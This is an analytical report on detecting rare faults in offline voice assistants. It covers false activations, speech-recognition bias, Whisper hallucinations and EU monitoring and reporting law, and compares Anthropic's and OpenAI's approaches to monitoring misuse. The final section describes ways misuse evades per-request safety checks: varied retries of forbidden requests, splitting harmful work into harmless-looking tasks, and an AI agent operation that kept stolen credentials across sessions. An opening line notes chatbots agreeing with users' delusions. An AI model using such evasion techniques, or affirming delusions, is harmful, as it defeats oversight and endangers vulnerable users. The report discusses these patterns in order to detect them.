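Some failures produce almost no complaints. For example, a person losing touch with reality is unlikely to report that a chatbot agreed with their delusions. OpenAI analysed real conversations to measure such cases. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

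These percentages need both a count and a denominator. Complaints provide neither, and an offline developer may not know how many devices are in use. When the number of installations sharing their data reached 100,000, Home Assistant (2021) wrote that it did not know the total because the software is "private by design". A company that sells hardware knows its sales, but it can't tell how many devices are still plugged in or how many commands each one handles.

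Rare events are hard to count even in a full set of records. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The door fault is equally rare. Suppose the developer received everything from all 100,000 homes and had software that caught 99% of the homes with an accidental unlocking and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. In an average month it would flag about ten homes correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, and staff would have to listen to recordings from the unaffected homes to find the real cases.

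People who review the flagged cases may also disagree. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The door fault is easier to review, provided the recording is clear.

### Reproducing it and linking the cases

Anthropic's investigation of its 2025 bugs is a rare documented case of privacy controls slowing engineers down. Willison quotes the company as saying that its controls limit when engineers can read conversations with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining "the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". An offline assistant extends this restriction to every conversation by default. Voluntary feedback is a partial solution, because a user who chooses to submit one bad interaction gives engineers what they need.

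One recording does not always reproduce a fault. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (*When Speakers Are All Ears*, 2020) played television programmes to smart speakers and found that most false activations did not recur consistently when they played the same audio again. An engineer who replayed a recording of the bedtime command might therefore find that the assistant locked the door correctly every time. Recordings from several homes would give the engineer a better chance of finding one that reliably reproduces the fault, or of spotting what the recordings have in common.

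But somebody first has to recognise that the cases belong together. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how difficult this can be. For six weeks in the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of widely differing symptoms. Three unrelated product changes had caused them. Each change affected different traffic at different times, so what users experienced depended on when they used the tool and which features they used.

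Dates, version numbers and settings help to separate such overlapping causes, and a product can send them without sending any speech. A complaint that "the assistant unlocked my door" usually includes none of them. Offline devices may make the causes harder to separate, because households that update at different times can be running different versions. The 100,000 devices in the example avoid this difficulty only because they all run the same version.

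### Confirming that a fix worked

OpenAI changed GPT-5's behaviour in October 2025, then measured the result both in real traffic and on difficult test conversations. It published the share of test answers that complied with its guidelines, so readers can calculate how far the share of undesired answers fell.

| Type of conversation | Compliant test answers, before and after | Fall in undesired answers, tests | Fall in undesired answers, real traffic |
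|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three areas but overstated it in two. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. A developer without telemetry would have had only the tests as evidence, and could have concluded that the update helped but not estimated how many bad answers remained in real use.

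### Voice failures that outsiders found

OpenAI could get its figures on distress only from its own traffic. For voice assistants, outside researchers without access to developers' telemetry have published much of the evidence, which weakens the case that telemetry is indispensable. But companies seldom publish what they learn from telemetry, so the published evidence doesn't show that they learn little from it.

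Outside researchers can easily study false activations because the speaker usually lights up. Dubois and colleagues put seven smart speakers in a cabinet, pointed a camera at them and played 134 hours of television from 12 programmes. They did this twice in the United States and twice in the United Kingdom. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations per hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. Most false activations were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted ten seconds or more. In a parallel study of 11 speakers, *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), each device had a light sensor attached, and two reviewers confirmed that nobody in the audio had spoken the wake word.

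Both methods would work on an offline assistant with an indicator light, but two of the other signals that Dubois and colleagues used, network traffic and the companies' own activation records, would be missing. Laboratory tests also measure only how often a speaker reacts to the programmes played, at the volume used. The rate in a home depends on who lives there and how often the television is on.

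Developers can study false activations that happen in actual use. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) of Samsung used 3,667 human-labelled interactions from a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were unintentional. That share describes their dataset, not the rate in homes. Their system treats reactions such as "stop", a repeated command or silence as hints that the assistant made a mistake, and learns from them on the device. At one setting, it intercepted 41% of the unintentional activations with this learning and 25% without it. At a more sensitive setting, learning reduced the share intercepted from 55% to 43%, but the system wrongly blocked far fewer genuine requests.

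The finished system sends no data anywhere, but the researchers needed production logs and human labels to find out whether it helped. An offline developer could use the same method but would have to get a similar dataset from another source.

Outsiders are better placed than most developers to measure unequal error rates because they can recruit speakers and record who they are. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight recognisers on about 43,000 recorded utterances. They used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Black speakers had the highest rate with all nine models. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model on this dataset, the rate was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

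The largest Whisper model tested had a higher error rate on Indian-accented English (19.0%) than the smallest (17.6%), although it did better overall. Half of its errors on this accent were added words. In one case, it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". A developer that chose the largest model for its better average would have made the assistant worse for these users, and an average from telemetry would have hidden the decline.

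These comparisons depend on how well the groups match in other respects. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines Fair-Speech, the dataset behind the comparison by ethnicity, and finds more errors for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group. Because there is no obvious reason for this, the paper attributes it to poor balancing of the subgroups. Such an imbalance would affect all nine models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But an earlier study of five commercial systems, which Ginjala and colleagues cite, also found roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers.

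The study closest to the door example is *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026), which analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading Alexa commands aloud. The researchers ran two Whisper models locally, as an offline assistant would. The models made significantly more errors for the 25 people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, and the gap was widest for commands that control devices in the home. The researchers found no such difference for people with mild cognitive impairment. The recordings came from the Alexa app, so even this outside study relied on records kept by a cloud product, though the researchers could have used their own microphones.

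Whisper also produces text when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 version on 42 clips of silence with faint background noise, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. For music the figure was 97%. Both figures rise to 100% if any output counts, even a lone full stop. Rates vary in other tests of the same model on non-speech audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% before applying their remedy.

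Real speech triggers the fault much less often. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, in which about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

Two of these faults can combine in an offline assistant. The television can set off the wake-word detector, and the recogniser can then turn music or noise into a sentence. Depending on the household and the software, that sentence may be a valid command, but no one has published a rate for how often this happens.

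Zolkepli's work also shows why ordinary pre-release tests miss the problem. He searched existing audio collections for clips that made a model fail in this way, and kept 54.7% of the clips from a collection of unedited YouTube sound but only 0.01% from a collection of clean read speech. A developer that tests only on clean speech would therefore conclude that the fault is very rare.

Fixes can mislead in the same way. One modified version of Whisper produced words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original. The modified model would have passed a test that counted only invented words, but in a home it would often miss what people said to it.

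Outside researchers usually know what the speaker meant, which telemetry usually doesn't record. *VoiceAlign* (2026) reports a user study in which people corrected text with an existing voice interface and 26.9% of their commands failed. About a third of the failures were timeouts, slightly more came from wrongly phrased commands, and the rest were recognition errors. The researchers could compare each command with its goal because they had set the tasks, whereas a developer has to guess the goal from a log.

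### What voice recordings have cost

The recordings that would help most with these tasks have repeatedly caused harm. In 2019, journalists revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had staff or contractors listen to samples of users' recordings. The Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. In 153 of them the assistant appeared to have started by mistake, so the people recorded had even less reason than other users to expect a listener. Dubois and colleagues note that some of the recordings sent to contractors contained private and intimate interactions.

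In a separate case about retention, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon in May 2023 of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and of failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million. The FTC argued that the recordings were valuable to Amazon for training Alexa to understand children. Any speech recogniser could plausibly make more errors with children's speech, so a developer trying to reduce those errors would be tempted to keep these recordings.

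Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a US class action about Siri, in a deal made public in January 2025. Users alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after false activations and that Apple had disclosed them to others. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

All three episodes concern audio or transcripts held by a company. An offline assistant that keeps speech in the home prevents this kind of harm.

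### The example with full and partial telemetry

The loss in safety for the 100,000 households can be roughly calculated. In the best case for telemetry, every device uploads its recordings and the developer recognises every fault, so the developer would see all ten cases that occur in an average month.

One odd case is easy to dismiss, so suppose the developer investigates once it receives three similar cases in a month. If cases are rare and independent, and the developer receives an average of *m* a month, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of at least three as 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2). If all devices report and *m* is 10, the chance is 99.7%. If only a random 10% of devices report, *m* is 1 and the chance falls to 8%.

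| Share of devices reporting | Expected cases per month | Chance of at least three | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 99.7% | 0.005% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 46% | 8% |
| 10% | 1 | 8% | 37% |

The developer could count cases over a longer period. If 10% of devices report, the developer would need about six months to have a 94% chance of collecting three cases, and by then the fault would have affected some 60 homes.

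The developer's estimate of the rate would also be imprecise. If all devices report and the developer counts ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 affected homes per month. If only a tenth of the devices report and the developer counts one case, the interval runs from less than one home to about 56.

The last column of the table matters for confirming a fix. If an update did nothing, the developer would still have a 37% chance of receiving no reports from its 10% sample in the month after release. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to wait three months without a report, compared with nine days under full telemetry.

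These figures overstate the benefit of full telemetry because they assume the developer recognises every fault in its data. If it recognised only half, the chance of seeing at least three in a month would drop from 99.7% to 88%. If staff instead listened to a random 1% of recordings, they would find one of these faults about every ten months, even though all of them were on the server.

The figures for partial telemetry are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if the reporting devices were a random sample. Households that choose to share data differ from those that don't. Home Assistant asked new users about sharing data during installation but never pressed existing users to do so in the interface, so its early sample probably leaned towards newer installations and people who followed its announcements.

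People who volunteer for surveys are also unusual. Open Home Foundation's *Anonymous and open to all* reports a survey of Home Assistant users in which 78.3% of the primary users worked or studied in technology or engineering. This is partly because Home Assistant attracts such people, but it also means a sample of volunteers may include few households that struggle with the technology.

The bias matters most when the homes less likely to report are also the ones with the fault. Suppose all ten monthly cases occur in 20,000 homes where people speak with an accent that the recogniser handles badly. If 4% of these homes agree to report and 11.5% of the others do, the overall share is still 10%. But the developer would see an average of 0.4 cases per month instead of one, and its chance of seeing at least three would be below 1%. Scaling up from its sample, it would estimate an average of four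 affected homes per month when there are ten.

Reports can also make the product look worse than it is, because enthusiasts with dozens of connected devices and unusual settings may run into more faults than ordinary households. A developer can correct for such differences only if it knows how the households that report differ from those that do not, and it receives no data from households that do not report.

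## Which laws require monitoring, and whether they reach an offline assistant

Several EU laws require companies to monitor products or report incidents, but none obliges the maker of an ordinary offline assistant to receive data from people's homes. The developer therefore cannot use a legal duty to monitor as grounds for collecting data from every device, even though volunteers may send too few reports, and from unrepresentative homes. Most of the reporting deadlines start only when the company learns that something has gone wrong.

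### Why an ordinary home assistant is not high-risk

Most of the AI Act's logging, monitoring and incident duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or recognising emotions. It can also be high-risk because it belongs to a product already covered by EU safety rules, such as a toy, a lift or radio equipment. A smart speaker with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is radio equipment.

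Under Article 6(1), AI in such a product is high-risk only if it is either a safety component of the product or the regulated product itself, and EU law also requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), most AI in thermostats, washing machines and televisions is not a safety component, because a failure causes only discomfort or a higher bill. The draft mentions smart door locks as a possible exception, depending on their design and foreseeable use. The assistant in the 100,000 homes has a fault that leaves a front door unlocked, so it could be a safety component.

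The developer could not avoid this just by advertising the assistant as a convenience. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, but still covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The assistant is still not covered because it doesn't need an independent safety assessment. The European Commission notes that makers of radio equipment may assess its safety themselves, even if they don't follow official standards. Some radio equipment needs an outside assessment for other reasons, such as interference, but under the Omnibus, assessments unrelated to health and safety don't count. On this reading, a speaker that can open the front door has the same status as one that only plays music. However, the guidelines are still a draft and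 predate the final wording of the Omnibus.

An assistant built into machinery, such as a motorised garage door, would come under different rules. The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including on logs, monitoring and incidents. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Features that would change the classification

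An assistant that detected stress in a user's voice and chose calmer music would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers emotion recognition based on biometric data. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft treats smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate in the same way. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that under the draft a provider cannot avoid the rule by calling an angry emotion an "angry attitude". Software that inferred mood only from the transcript would not be using biometric data and should fall outside this entry. The voice feature could be illegal in an office, since the European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned practices.

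Annex III also covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls or to decide who gets help first. An assistant that dials 112 when someone shouts for help only places a call. If it questioned the caller and judged whether the case needed an ambulance, it would come much closer to the listed use.

Medical functions could make the assistant high-risk as a product. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment under the EU's medical device rules, so an assistant that listened to coughs for signs of lung disease would probably be high-risk. The European Commission cites music recommendation in a connected toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. But a toy that has an AI safety component is high-risk if the toy rules call for independent assessment, even when its maker may avoid that assessment by following official standards.

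The Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Formally, it delayed only the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets most of their requirements. The articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but they have little practical effect until the definition applies. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives the same two later dates for incident reporting.

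According to the law firm Cooley, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model, exempt from the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A stress-detecting assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting those duties.

### Logs that the provider cannot reach

If the developer sells a new version of its assistant in 2028 that also judges whether a call for help needs an ambulance, that version is high-risk. The developer is its "provider", the Act's term for whoever places an AI system on the market under its own name.

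Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, support the provider's monitoring, and let professional users check how the system is working. Article 12 does not require the system to send the logs anywhere, so logs kept on the device can comply.

Under Article 19, the provider must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 places the same duty, with the same limit, on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally. A household isn't a deployer because the definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, excludes any "personal non-professional activity".

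| Where the assistant is and where its logs go | Who controls the logs | Who must keep them for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Care home, logs stay on the device | The care home | The care home, as deployer |
| Private home, logs stay on the device | The household | Nobody |
| Private home, device uploads its logs | The provider, for the uploaded copy | The provider |

The Act doesn't define "control", but it makes more sense to ask who can read, keep or delete the log in practice than who designed it. If a provider controlled a local log just because it designed the format, chose when the device deletes old entries and could change both with an update, the limit would exclude almost nothing, since every provider designs its own logs. A provider that had built in remote access but chose not to use it would have a weaker case that the log was outside its control.

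Under the GDPR, a provider that makes devices store transcripts for its own technicians could be the controller of those transcripts, even if the AI Act does not require it to keep them.

Even a provider without control of the log has to make it usable, because Article 12 requires logging that facilitates post-market monitoring, and a log that nobody can extract does not. At a minimum, the household should be able to export the log, or a technician should be able to read it when the device comes in for repair. Official standards will presumably add detail, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which was updated that month.

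### What Article 72 accepts as monitoring

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply these data, or the provider may collect them through "other sources".

Article 72 doesn't mention telemetry. Its "other sources" could include paid test households, complaints, returned devices, laboratory tests and published research. However, just waiting for complaints would hardly be active or systematic, so a provider that receives no data has to seek it out.

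The data must also allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. A panel of 200 households could show whether the recogniser still achieves the overall accuracy the provider declared. But it would detect the door fault only about once every four years, which makes it nearly useless for monitoring that fault. Whether the provider must look for such rare faults depends on what is proportionate. If the assistant controls locks or decides about ambulances, the provider would struggle to defend relying on a panel of that size alone.

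Because Article 72 lets the provider choose its sources, it is also a weak argument for uploading data without a household's consent.

Professional users supply some of the missing information. Under Article 26, a care home must monitor the assistant according to the instructions for use and stop using it if it may present a risk. According to the consultancy RSM, the home must also alert the provider and the authorities "without undue delay", and report directly if it cannot reach the provider. Families have no such duty, so the provider would learn more from care homes than from the same number of private homes.

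The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The original Act provided for a binding template, but the Omnibus replaced several such instruments with guidance, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. The guidance would be a good place to explain what a provider without telemetry has to do.

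### When a provider becomes aware of an incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system probably caused the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights.

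A private home has no deployer, so the deadline depends on the provider alone. If the family doesn't report the incident and the device sends no data, the 15-day reporting period never starts.

The Act doesn't define awareness. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) bases its examples of serious harm on EU guidance for medical devices, under which a manufacturer is aware once any employee receives information about a potentially serious incident. If the same approach applied to AI, an email to customer support would start the reporting period even if nobody responsible for safety had read it, but someone would still have to send that email. Article 73 has no wording that treats a provider as aware of incidents it should have discovered, although a provider that failed to look for them could be in breach of Article 72.

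The door fault also shows how much Article 73 leaves out. The draft counts indirect harm, such as when an AI misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, a burglary through a door that the assistant unlocked could be a serious incident if the damage was serious enough. But an unlocked door that nobody enters causes no harm, so it is not a serious incident. Even with full telemetry, the provider would not have to report most of the ten faults in an average month, and the authorities would hear nothing about a hazard that was bound to cause harm eventually.

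Once a provider learns of an incident, it must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The draft gives changing log files and overwriting data as examples. Automatically deleting log entries after a week probably doesn't breach this rule, because the deletion isn't part of an investigation, but the evidence may be gone before anyone complains. An update that cleared the logs on all 100,000 devices during an investigation would be harder to excuse.

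Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for not reporting a serious incident at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the Commission did not release a draft until that September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft on a page written after the Omnibus.

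### Models that run on other people's hardware

The AI Act has separate duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Qwen3 8B, the model that Popular AI recommends for home assistants, has about 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common estimate is six operations per parameter and token:

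6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴

That is about a sixth of the threshold, so a model that fits on a small home computer will usually fall outside these duties. However, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and some much larger models are available to download.

Article 55(1)(c) requires makers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty applies regardless of who runs the model, even if the maker publishes it under an open licence.

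Companies may sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply. The Code suggests ways to meet this duty without access to users' conversations, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and monitoring of public forums and software repositories. To find serious incidents, signatories should also check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for companies that build on the model to report problems. The reporting deadlines again start when the model maker becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

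These methods suit a harm that becomes public, such as a cyberattack. A family that finds its door unlocked is unlikely to know which company made the language model, so it is much more likely to complain to the device maker. The model maker then depends on the device maker to pass the complaint on.

In one ban in the Omnibus, EU lawmakers were willing to expect less monitoring from a provider that no longer controls its system. The ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against such use. In their explanation of the ban, the European Parliament and Council suggest that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, could follow and report misuse. When observed or reported misuse calls for a correction, what is reasonable depends partly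 on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. The passage concerns only this ban.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to ordinary offline assistants because it covers digital products that people can be expected to connect to another device or a network, even if that device is only a lock in the same house. It lists smart-home virtual assistants and smart door locks as "important products", whose makers must follow official standards or get an outside assessment before sale. That assessment does not make an assistant high-risk under the AI Act, because the Cyber Resilience Act is not on the AI Act's exhaustive list of product laws.

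Two requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act seem to conflict. A product may process only the data, personal or otherwise, that it needs for its intended purpose. It must also provide security information by "recording and monitoring relevant internal activity", including access to its functions and changes to them. Users must be able to opt out of this recording and monitoring.

An offline assistant can meet both requirements with a local log, since Annex I doesn't require the device to send the information to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may switch the log on by default, but an upload generally needs the household's consent first. For the door fault, the log might show that a voice command opened the lock at 23:10, which would help a family find out why the door was open. It would not show that somebody had asked the assistant to lock the door, because a record of access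 doesn't need to include the recording or transcript.

These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report security problems has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, and it extends to products sold before that date. The manufacturer must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

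If an intruder exploited a software bug to open doors, the developer would have to report it. The developer might also have to report someone playing a recording of the wake word through a window, if that counts as exploiting a flaw in the product. If the assistant simply misheard a command and no attacker was involved, there would probably be no reporting deadline.

The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. Without telemetry, this evidence would usually have to come from a customer, the police or a security researcher. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to test their products' security regularly and publish a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities. Those duties could reveal flaws without any data from users' homes.

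Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the Act, and a foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use can count as a "steward" with fewer obligations. A company that sells a finished assistant containing such software is still responsible for the whole product.

### Accidents and compensation

The older Radio Equipment Directive comes closest to requiring manufacturers to monitor for mishearings. When the risk makes it appropriate, they must test samples of equipment already on the market, investigate complaints and, if necessary, keep a register of them. A voice-controlled lock is a good candidate for such tests. Manufacturers can meet this duty without telemetry, but the directive doesn't specify how many samples to test or how rare a fault the tests should be able to find.

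The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024 (AREA, *Updates on selected EU legislation*, 2026). Article 20 requires a manufacturer to notify the authorities of an accident in which its product caused death or serious harm to someone's health or safety, without undue delay from the moment it "knows about the accident". Importers and distributors that learn of an accident must tell the manufacturer. A burglary in which nobody was hurt would not have to be reported under this article. An intruder's attack on a resident might, but only once the developer learned that the attack had happened and that its assistant might have opened the door.

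Liability under the new Product Liability Directive does not depend on what the manufacturer knew. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. To claim compensation, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The 100,000 devices already in people's homes remain under the 1985 directive, which also requires no proof of carelessness but gives claimants less help with evidence.

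Under the new directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A developer that never received logs cannot disclose them, and not having them isn't a refusal. It would still have to hand over what it did have, such as test results and complaints.

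Other presumptions are more dangerous for a developer without data. A court presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals include in this presumption products that lack legally required means of logging, so from December 2027 leaving out the security log could weaken the developer's defence. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A recogniser's mistake that doesn't recur when an engineer replays the recording could well meet this test.

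The developer may rebut these presumptions, but it needs evidence. It might use field data to show that a faulty software version had never reached the claimant's device, or that in similar cases somebody had used a phone app rather than a voice command. Without field data, it can rely only on laboratory tests and the log in the claimant's home. The claimant therefore holds the decisive record, which the company would usually hold if the product were cloud-based. Under the directive, the developer can request relevant evidence from the claimant, just as the claimant can from the developer.

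The developer also can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the fault. The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but it depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the developer knew. Mishearing is a well-known weakness of speech recognisers, so the defence would probably fail.

### Whether the laws reward not knowing

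| Law | Does it reach the ordinary offline assistant? | What triggers the duty or liability | Effect of receiving no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | No | Selling a high-risk system | The provider must find other sources |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | A serious incident of which the provider or deployer becomes aware | In a private home, the deadline may never start |
| Radio Equipment Directive | Yes | Enough risk to make sample tests appropriate | None: the tests are still due |
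| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident of which the manufacturer becomes aware | The deadline may never start |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Yes | A serious accident that the manufacturer knows about | The duty may never arise |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if marketed after 9 December 2026 | Damage caused by a defect | Liability remains, with less evidence for a defence |

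The reporting rules favour the developer that knows less. Two companies might sell the same faulty assistant. One counts how often users quickly reverse lock commands, finds the fault and investigates, and soon learns of a case in which a resident was hurt. It must then notify the authorities, and its records could help the victim in court. The other company collects nothing and has nothing to report. Lawmakers had a sensible reason to base the duty to report on what a company knows, since no company can report an event it hasn't heard of, but this means that looking for faults creates legal work that a competitor can avoid.

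Liability, by contrast, gives the competitor a reason to look for faults, because it also has to pay for the damage they cause. The strength of this incentive depends on the fault. The door fault causes about 120 accidental unlockings a year. Suppose that one in 50 leads to a break-in with €5,000 of damage for which the developer is liable. If every victim claims successfully, the expected cost is 2.4 × €5,000, or €12,000 a year. If only a quarter of them realise that the assistant opened the door, it falls to €3,000. Either sum is far less than the salary of an engineer to look for the fault. Failing to find a fault that injured people or affected many more homes could be very expensive.

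On balance, then, these laws give developers of assistants that are not high-risk an advantage if they don't know about rare faults that cause moderate harm. Article 72 of the AI Act takes a better approach because it requires active monitoring but leaves the method open. A similar duty for any assistant that can open a lock, switch on a cooker or call for help would remove much of that advantage, and developers could comply without recording anyone who had not agreed to it.

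## How cloud developers monitor misuse without keeping customers' data

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether an AI developer has to hold its customers' data to notice misuse. The customers were businesses that used the companies' strongest models over the internet, a very different setting from a voice assistant at home. But both companies eventually adopted ways to monitor customers whose records they do not hold, and the developer of an offline assistant could copy parts of these methods.

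### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Business customers of AI companies can often arrange "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, at first Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would instead keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, on every platform that offered the models. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this rule overrides any earlier zero-retention promise from the company. Customers who wanted zero retention had to use other Claude models.

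Most users saw no change, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. OpenAI also keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days by default. The dispute was therefore about customers, such as banks, hospitals and law firms, that had negotiated an exemption.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows only across many requests. Somebody might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or split a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Software that checks each request separately and then discards it can't connect such events. Sanchit Vir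 Gogia, an industry analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), agrees that detecting behaviour over time requires keeping some record of it.

Under the 30-day rule, software searches the stored data for harmful content. In the June version, Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the software flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

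The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is looser. It refers to "potential harm" without "serious", gives flagging only as an example of when staff may read a conversation, and no longer mentions the tools that prevent copying. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The new wording doesn't prove that Anthropic's practice has changed, but it shows why some customers dislike this arrangement even if they trust the company today, since whoever holds the data can later change the rules for using it.

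### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that searches for patterns across requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff.

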